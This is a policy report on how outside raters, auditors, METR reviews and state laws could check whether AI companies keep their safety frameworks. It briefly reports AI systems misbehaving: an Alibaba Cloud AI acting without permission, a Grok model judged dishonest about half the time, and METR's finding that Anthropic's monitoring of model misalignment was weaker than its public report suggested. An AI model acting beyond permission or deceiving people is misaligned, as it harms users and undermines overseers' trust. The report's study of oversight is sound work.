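| One breach for GPT-5.3-Codex and one for the missing tiers | 23% | 3rd |
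| One breach for GPT-5.3-Codex and three for the missing tiers | 13% | 8th |

The rating would therefore depend more on how the rater judged two disputes than on almost anything in OpenAI's framework. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model ships. The GPT-5.3-Codex report was inconsistent. Its introduction said OpenAI was "activating associated safeguards", but a later page said the company's measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

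When public claims conflict, Mushkani uses the more conservative interpretation and records the discrepancy in a public log. A rater following that rule would probably count the GPT-5.3-Codex case as a breach. OpenAI could fairly object that a nonprofit's reading of a safety report is not a legal ruling. A safer rule would deduct points only for breaches that the company has admitted or an authority has confirmed, and list the others as disputed. But an authority may take years to decide, and meanwhile OpenAI would keep its 33% even if the accusations were true.

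Deducting points for breaches also penalises candour, since companies themselves disclose many of the breaches that outsiders know about. Mushkani doesn't penalise disclosed incidents, and gives credit when a company publishes a proper explanation of what went wrong. FLI's reviewers similarly credited Alibaba Cloud with having "properly addressed" an incident in which its AI had acted without permission. This approach encourages disclosure, but if a rater applied it to breaches of a framework, a company could repeatedly break its framework and earn points for explaining each breach well.

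A compromise would be to deduct less for a breach that the company reports itself. Suppose a rater takes off two points for a breach the company discloses and five for one that somebody else exposes. If a company thinks there is a one in five chance of exposure, hiding a breach costs it one point on average:

0.2 × 5 = 1

The company loses two points if it discloses the breach, which is more than it can expect to lose by staying silent. To make disclosure the better choice, the rater would have to deduct more than ten points for a hidden breach that outsiders discover. That is more than Cohere's entire score of 8%. When outsiders discover few breaches, slightly reducing the penalty for disclosed breaches doesn't give companies enough reason to disclose them.

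### Credit for keeping a promise when it hurts

A company gives better evidence of its intentions when it follows through on a difficult commitment, as Anthropic did when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. SaferAI currently gives up to 3.25 points for a promise to pause. A rater could give one point for the promise and reserve the rest for a company that has paused when its framework required it.

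A rater could give credit only to companies that declare a threshold crossed and then act. Declaring it would then bring at least a small reward, which would slightly offset the pressure on a company to find that its model hasn't reached the threshold.

Raters would find it hard to award this credit fairly. A company with weak models may never reach a threshold, so it would have no chance to earn the points. A company that fixes a problem early would get less credit than one that cancels a launch at the last moment. Outsiders also can't easily tell a delay for safety from a delay because the product wasn't ready.

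A rater who scored only adherence would have to ignore OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, because no written rule seems to have required it. That seems wrong if the purpose is to reward good conduct, so such a rating would need to score decisions like this one separately.

### Promises that are vague or don't last

The easiest way to avoid a deduction for breaking a promise is to promise nothing definite. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect certain dangerous models from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". If someone stole one, Meta could say that better protection had not been practicable, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

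A rater can limit the advantage of making vague promises by including promises that nobody can check in a company's total. Suppose one company makes ten definite promises and keeps eight. Another makes two definite promises and eight vague ones, and keeps both definite ones. The second company has kept 100% of its checkable promises and the first 80%, but as a share of all ten promises, the second has demonstrably kept only 20% and the first still 80%. Publishing both percentages would show that the second company's perfect record covers only two of its ten promises.

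The rater still has to decide which promises are definite, and a company could raise its percentage by deleting the vague ones. Wang and colleagues recommend that every commitment state its specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it, which would leave raters much less to decide.

Companies can also weaken a promise before they break it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls itself a "living document" and lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026. A rater who always uses the latest version will never record a violation when a company deletes a promise and then acts against it.

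A rater could judge a company against the strongest version of its safety framework in force during the past year. This would be easy to apply to Anthropic, which dates its versions. Until February 2027, the rater would hold Anthropic to version 2.2, which the company replaced on 24 February 2026. But this would also penalize a company for correcting a rule that had turned out to be useless.

A narrower rule would penalise only changes a company makes when one of its models is about to exceed the old limit. Those are the most suspicious changes, but outsiders seldom know how close an unreleased model is to a limit. A rater can more easily penalise a company for weakening its policy without explaining why. Stelling and colleagues found that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate revision from a retreat.

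Some companies also have more than one framework. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead of the Frontier Compliance Framework the company wrote for California's law, because the older document was more comprehensive. That choice makes sense for rating policy. It is less clearly right for rating adherence, because the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and the compliance framework, which has fewer commitments, is the one with legal force. Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass an audit against the compliance framework because it "was designed to be easy to pass".

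### Rewarding easy promises

A rating based only on adherence would encourage companies to promise little. Suppose one developer, Cedar, promises 20 hours of outside testing and provides all 20, while another, Elm, promises 200 hours and provides 160. Cedar gets 100% for adherence and Elm gets 80%, although Elm provided eight times as much outside testing.

xAI provides a real example. Some time after it released Grok Code Fast 1, it released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher reports scored 49% on the same test, just inside xAI's limit of 50%. On that commitment, a rating of adherence would give xAI full marks for a model that was dishonest about half the time.

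The rubric from Alaga and colleagues has the same weakness within its adherence category. A company that lowers its targets should get a higher grade for feasibility, because lower targets are easier to meet. Multiplying the adherence score by an effectiveness score can correct for this. If graders rate the effectiveness of 20 hours of testing at 0.1 and of 200 hours at 0.8, Cedar gets 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 and Elm gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But the graders have to choose those effectiveness scores, and nobody has established how many hours of testing are enough.

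A rating could also judge every company against a standard that it didn't write. Gallagher compares this with financial auditing in the United States, where the nonprofit Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also cites Dean Ball's counterargument that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

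A rater could act sooner than a legislature and revise its standard with every edition. It might ask how many hours outside specialists spent testing each new model, what access they had, and whether their findings delayed the release. Elm would then score higher than Cedar, regardless of what either had promised. Birch, whose staff spend a month attacking every model, could also earn credit for its testing if it let an outsider check it.

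## Who could check adherence from the inside, and how far can they be trusted?

An auditor with access to Alder's testing logs would soon find that its specialists had a weekend with the model instead of 200 hours. Accountants and inspectors do such checks in many industries, and a few organisations have begun similar work at AI companies. Their reports could give raters evidence of adherence that frameworks and system cards lack. How useful the reports are depends on what the reviewers see, who pays them and how much they can publish.

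### How a compliance review would work

In a compliance review, an independent party with inside access checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues, who worked out how companies could commission such reviews, distinguish them from reviews of whether the framework itself is adequate.

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer and find that none is good at everything. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of checking whether companies follow rules and of handling confidential information, but they know little about advanced AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but as of 2025 they had never done a compliance review. Consulting firms, security auditors and firms that audit ordinary business uses of AI also have gaps. Law firms are skilled at interviewing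 staff, and in many countries legal privilege protects what they find. This privilege might persuade a nervous company to let them in, but it would also help the company keep bad findings private. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining reviewers, for example an accounting firm with an evaluation organisation.

Reviews may improve conduct as well as measure it. Research on auditing suggests that employees do better work when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers. But employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on the launch under review. A company's lawyers may also worry about written warnings, because one that nobody acted on could help prove negligence in court.

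### Turning a promise into controls

A reviewer can grade each sentence of a framework as written, which takes little effort, but vague sentences leave a lot to the reviewer's opinion. Homewood and colleagues describe a more exact method that is common in finance. The company or a firm it hires first translates each promise into controls, which are specific procedures or technical measures that either exist or don't. The reviewer then tests a random selection of these controls.

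Alder's promise of 200 hours of outside testing and a signed, published decision could become three controls:

| Control | What the reviewer would check |
|---|---|
| Outside specialists log at least 200 hours on the version that Alder plans to release | Time logs, invoices and interviews with the specialists |
| If the specialists get past the safeguards, the release stays blocked until Alder fixes the problem and they test the new version for another 200 hours | Records of successful attacks and of changes to the model |
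| The chief risk officer signs before the release and publishes the reasons | Dates of the signature, the release and the publication |

If three specialists each worked ten hours each day of the weekend, they logged 60 hours, and Alder fails the first control by 140 hours.

Writing controls also settles questions that the original promise left open. Alder's framework didn't specify whether the 200 hours start again after a fix, but the second control does. OpenAI and the Midas Project might have argued less about GPT-5.3-Codex if OpenAI had specified beforehand how it would measure long-range autonomy. But the company usually writes the controls, so it can settle every open question in its own favour. Alder could decide that the count never restarts, and a reviewer who tested only the controls would find nothing wrong.

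Random selection can also miss failures. Suppose Alder has 40 controls, four of them don't work, and the reviewer tests ten. The chance that all four broken controls fall outside the sample is:

(30 ÷ 40) × (29 ÷ 39) × (28 ÷ 38) × (27 ÷ 37) ≈ 0.30

Alder would therefore get a clean result about three times in ten. A reviewer could reduce that risk by always testing the controls that matter most, such as those that block a release.

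Homewood and colleagues also consider grading the maturity of complex processes on five levels, from improvised to continuously improved. Companies in other fields often aim for the third level, where staff consistently follow a fully defined process. Such grading would suit a commitment like forecasting when a model will reach a threshold, which a company can do well or badly. But it is expensive to set up, and companies rarely use it to check compliance.

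### From a minimal review to a full one

Homewood and colleagues outline three versions of a review, which differ so much that the bare statement "we had a compliance review" means little.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and specialists in the relevant fields |
| Evidence | Documents about how the company governs itself | Those documents, records of procedures and staff interviews | All of these, plus observation of daily work and technical data |
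| Method | Grade the framework's own wording | Test a light set of controls | Test a full set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company has failed to comply | It delays nothing | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

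Alder could easily pass the minimalist version because it has a named risk officer and a well-written framework, and the reviewer would never see the testing logs. Such a review would repeat the mistake of auditors in other industries who mostly corrected paperwork. Even in the comprehensive version, the public gets only a summary, while selected outsiders such as government bodies might see the detailed results in private. A rater would have to ask to be included in that group.

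By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both promised to commission compliance reviews, but that did not commit them to publishing the results. On a minimal reading, either company could keep its promise by announcing that a review had taken place. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports seem to be the closest published work, but they examine the company's claims about danger rather than its compliance with each clause of its framework.

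Reviews also cost money, because managers have to negotiate terms and lawyers have to supervise what reviewers see. Some of these costs are the same for small and large companies, so if raters gave a lot of credit for reviews, the biggest developers could earn it most easily. Reviewers can also leak secrets or have them stolen. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can limit this risk with document rooms, restricted permissions and a record of every file a reviewer opens.

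A compliance review would do little for Birch, the invented company with good habits and a two-page framework of generalities. A reviewer could watch its staff spend a month attacking a new model, but would have little to check that work against because Birch has promised almost nothing.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a broader check in which auditors could recognise Birch's work. The auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice, so they would assess adequacy as well as adherence. The audit would include models that only staff use, how the company protects its secrets, and how it decides whether a model is safe to release.

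Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover one system. AAL-1 matches the best practice of January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for all developers of advanced AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, where auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the whole company. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

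No audit possible today can give a rater complete confirmation, because a determined company might still have hidden a serious problem. But an auditor who can question staff and compare records is much harder to fool than a rater who reads a system card.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have extensive access to AI companies. Depending on the level, auditors might examine the inside of a model, how the company trained it, how much computing power each project received, and records of meetings. Some auditors might see the most sensitive material only on the company's premises. An AI system might also summarise information too sensitive for any auditor to read directly, although the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

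Audit findings can also go out of date quickly, because a company can change a model or its safeguards within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine periodic checks of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with new reviews after a release or a serious incident.

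Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR and Apollo Research. They have an interest in creating demand for auditors, but they also know better than most what companies refuse to show.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR has had more publicly documented access to Anthropic than a rater working from documents could expect. Its reviews show that inside access can add a lot, though much can remain hidden from readers.

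In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) read the report and some unpublished material, and agreed with the conclusion but not the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about overall risk, partly because too few people had answered and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields.

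METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after this and prepared a second review to match the revision. The correction made the report more accurate, but it was not itself a change in Anthropic's practices.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also covered the danger that its models might pursue unintended goals. METR assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

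The three reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rater who had read everything Anthropic published, however carefully, would therefore have thought too well of its monitoring.

However, Jurkovic and colleagues call this check relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's own internal report. If its writers had left something out of that version too, the reviewers might not have known.

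METR went further in a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

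Even with this access, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its main benchmark gave an acceleration of 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An auditor can expect a clear answer when checking whether 200 hours of testing took place, but may see all the data and still be unsure whether a company has crossed a threshold for the speed of research.

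### What the public version left out

The speed of research mattered because Anthropic's policy has an early warning threshold for it. In its public August report, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

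The public sentence wasn't false, since it matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out the doubt that an outsider needed to know about to judge whether Anthropic was near its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

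Karnofsky had said that strict thresholds pressured Anthropic to find that its models fell short of them. In this case, an outside reviewer looked at the evidence and was less sure that they did. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing with American securities regulators that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The timing doesn't show that METR's review caused the change.

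Readers can't check METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since a faster race could make everyone less safe, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping such information from rivals.

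METR kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer?

An auditor who depends on a company for money has a reason to be lenient with it. Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors want to keep large clients, and that the pressure is greatest on small firms that get a large share of their revenue from one client. Selling the same company other services creates a further conflict of interest. But an audit firm also has a reason to be strict, because it needs to protect its reputation. Companies hire well-known auditors partly so that others will believe the results.

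Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture has most of these problems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its newest models and test its safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither was available yet. No standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

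A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not seem to fully meet that standard. Anthropic may still be right that a paid evaluator is better than none, particularly if other evaluators can contradict its findings.

METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research, though it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that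 an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

METR's public criticisms of Anthropic make it harder to believe that friendship has silenced METR. But Gyges is still right about authority. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but METR needs Anthropic's permission to stay, while those examiners don't need the bank's. An evaluator that knows a harsh report could end its access might soften the report without anyone asking it to.

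The terms have improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Under the arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Сизов (2026) quotes the conditions in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic can't veto publication. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data or the design of its models, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

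Those categories are narrower than the terms METR described for its November assessment, which let Anthropic redact any information that wasn't already public. That assessment began in August, so older terms may have applied. Later reports should show whether the narrower categories lead to fewer redactions.

Brundage and colleagues recommend stronger protection for auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could remove their accreditation, as one does for the accountants who audit American public companies. Until something like this exists, the company under review will usually decide who reviews it and for how long.

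### What the law adds

A law can require access and publication, which no evaluator can do alone. Three American states and the European Union have rules relevant to safety frameworks.

| Law or code | Main help in checking adherence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
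| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers must have annual independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories assess their own adherence to their frameworks | Published in July 2025 |

California's law depends heavily on what companies write. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the state trusts developers to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and to disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, and if it accepts vague ones, there will be little to verify. It also has to decide how to sort through incident reports, which companies must normally file within 15 days.

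New York's law allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, the same as California's maximum, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents could give outsiders earlier warning than California's rule, if the state publishes the reports.

Illinois goes furthest, with a law that the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers. A rater could then expect regular evidence about every large developer the law covers, rather than only those that invite outsiders in. But the first audits are more than a year away, and a developer could release several generations of models before then.

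How useful the auditors are will also depend on which document they audit against. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, the campaigner who had found no ambiguity in OpenAI's framework. Calvin says Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. If Calvin's description is right, an auditor could pass Anthropic against that document without examining its internal use of models.

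The EU code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Homewood and colleagues noted that a draft recommended companies assess whether they would adhere to their frameworks. The final version commits signatories to assess both adequacy and adherence, normally every year. A regulator can question the assessment, but the company writes it, so by itself it is self-reported practice.

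No fine for breaking a safety framework appears to have become public under any of these rules. The New York and Illinois laws aren't yet in force. California has received at least two public accusations against OpenAI under SB 53, but its attorney general's November lawsuit against the company relies on older laws.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

A review improves safety only if somebody responds to it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public signs of a response. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations produced on advanced AI models from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings, of which 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk.

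For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if the company announced a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments did little better. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings they could trace, and only one case involved a binding action.

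The 86% may overstate how many dangers companies ignored, because a company that fixes a fault quietly, or without crediting the outsider who found it, is counted as having done nothing. The number of such fixes is unknown, but if companies had made them in half of the 154 cases with no recorded response, the true share with a response would be 102 out of 179, or 57%.

Most of these findings also came from tests of models, not from checks of whether a company followed its framework. A reviewer who discovers a broken promise may be harder to ignore, especially if a state can fine the company for it. Still, the study suggests that raters could ask of any review what the company changed afterwards and who confirmed the change. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and following them up, like those in food, drugs and transport. Homewood and colleagues' more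 ambitious reviews partly do this by delaying certain actions until the company complies.

### Using a redacted report

A rater who receives a heavily redacted review can still learn a good deal from how the reviewers worked. *Audit Cards* proposes that evaluators attach to every report a standard summary of their backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access. A rater could start with that summary and give much less weight to a review of one company document than to one based on eleven weeks of interviews and data.

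The rater should then find out whether the missing material affected the verdict. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that no further redactions were important to its conclusions except where the report noted them. Readers can therefore follow most of the reasoning in that report, but they have to take much more on trust in METR's later study of Anthropic's research.

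Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but mostly because of the models' limits, so their agreement doesn't justify giving Anthropic's safeguards full credit. Their review also gives raters a reason to be more cautious about Anthropic's other public statements on monitoring, even if they don't know what the withheld examples were.

Bad findings from a weak review deserve more attention than good ones. In the earlier invented example, 50 of 100 companies follow their frameworks, and a thorough check passes 90% of those and 10% of the others. Suppose that a reviewer looks mainly at paperwork and wants to be hired again. This reviewer still passes 45 of the 50 companies that follow their frameworks, but also passes 25 of the 50 that don't. The chance that a company with a pass follows its framework is:

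45 ÷ (45 + 25) = 64%

That is far below the 90% for the thorough check. But only five of the 30 companies that fail follow their frameworks, so a fail lowers the chance that a company does so from 50% to 17%. A rater should therefore usually believe criticism from a reviewer who has reasons to be lenient.

Comparing companies is harder, because Anthropic has let METR publish more about its internal evidence than most developers have let anyone publish about theirs. If a rater took points off Anthropic for METR's criticisms, a company that had refused all reviewers could overtake it. The rater could instead narrow the range of plausible adherence scores for a company that has had a serious review, and leave a wide range with a low minimum for one that hasn't. Anthropic's range should widen again as it releases new models, since METR's November verdict was about July's models.
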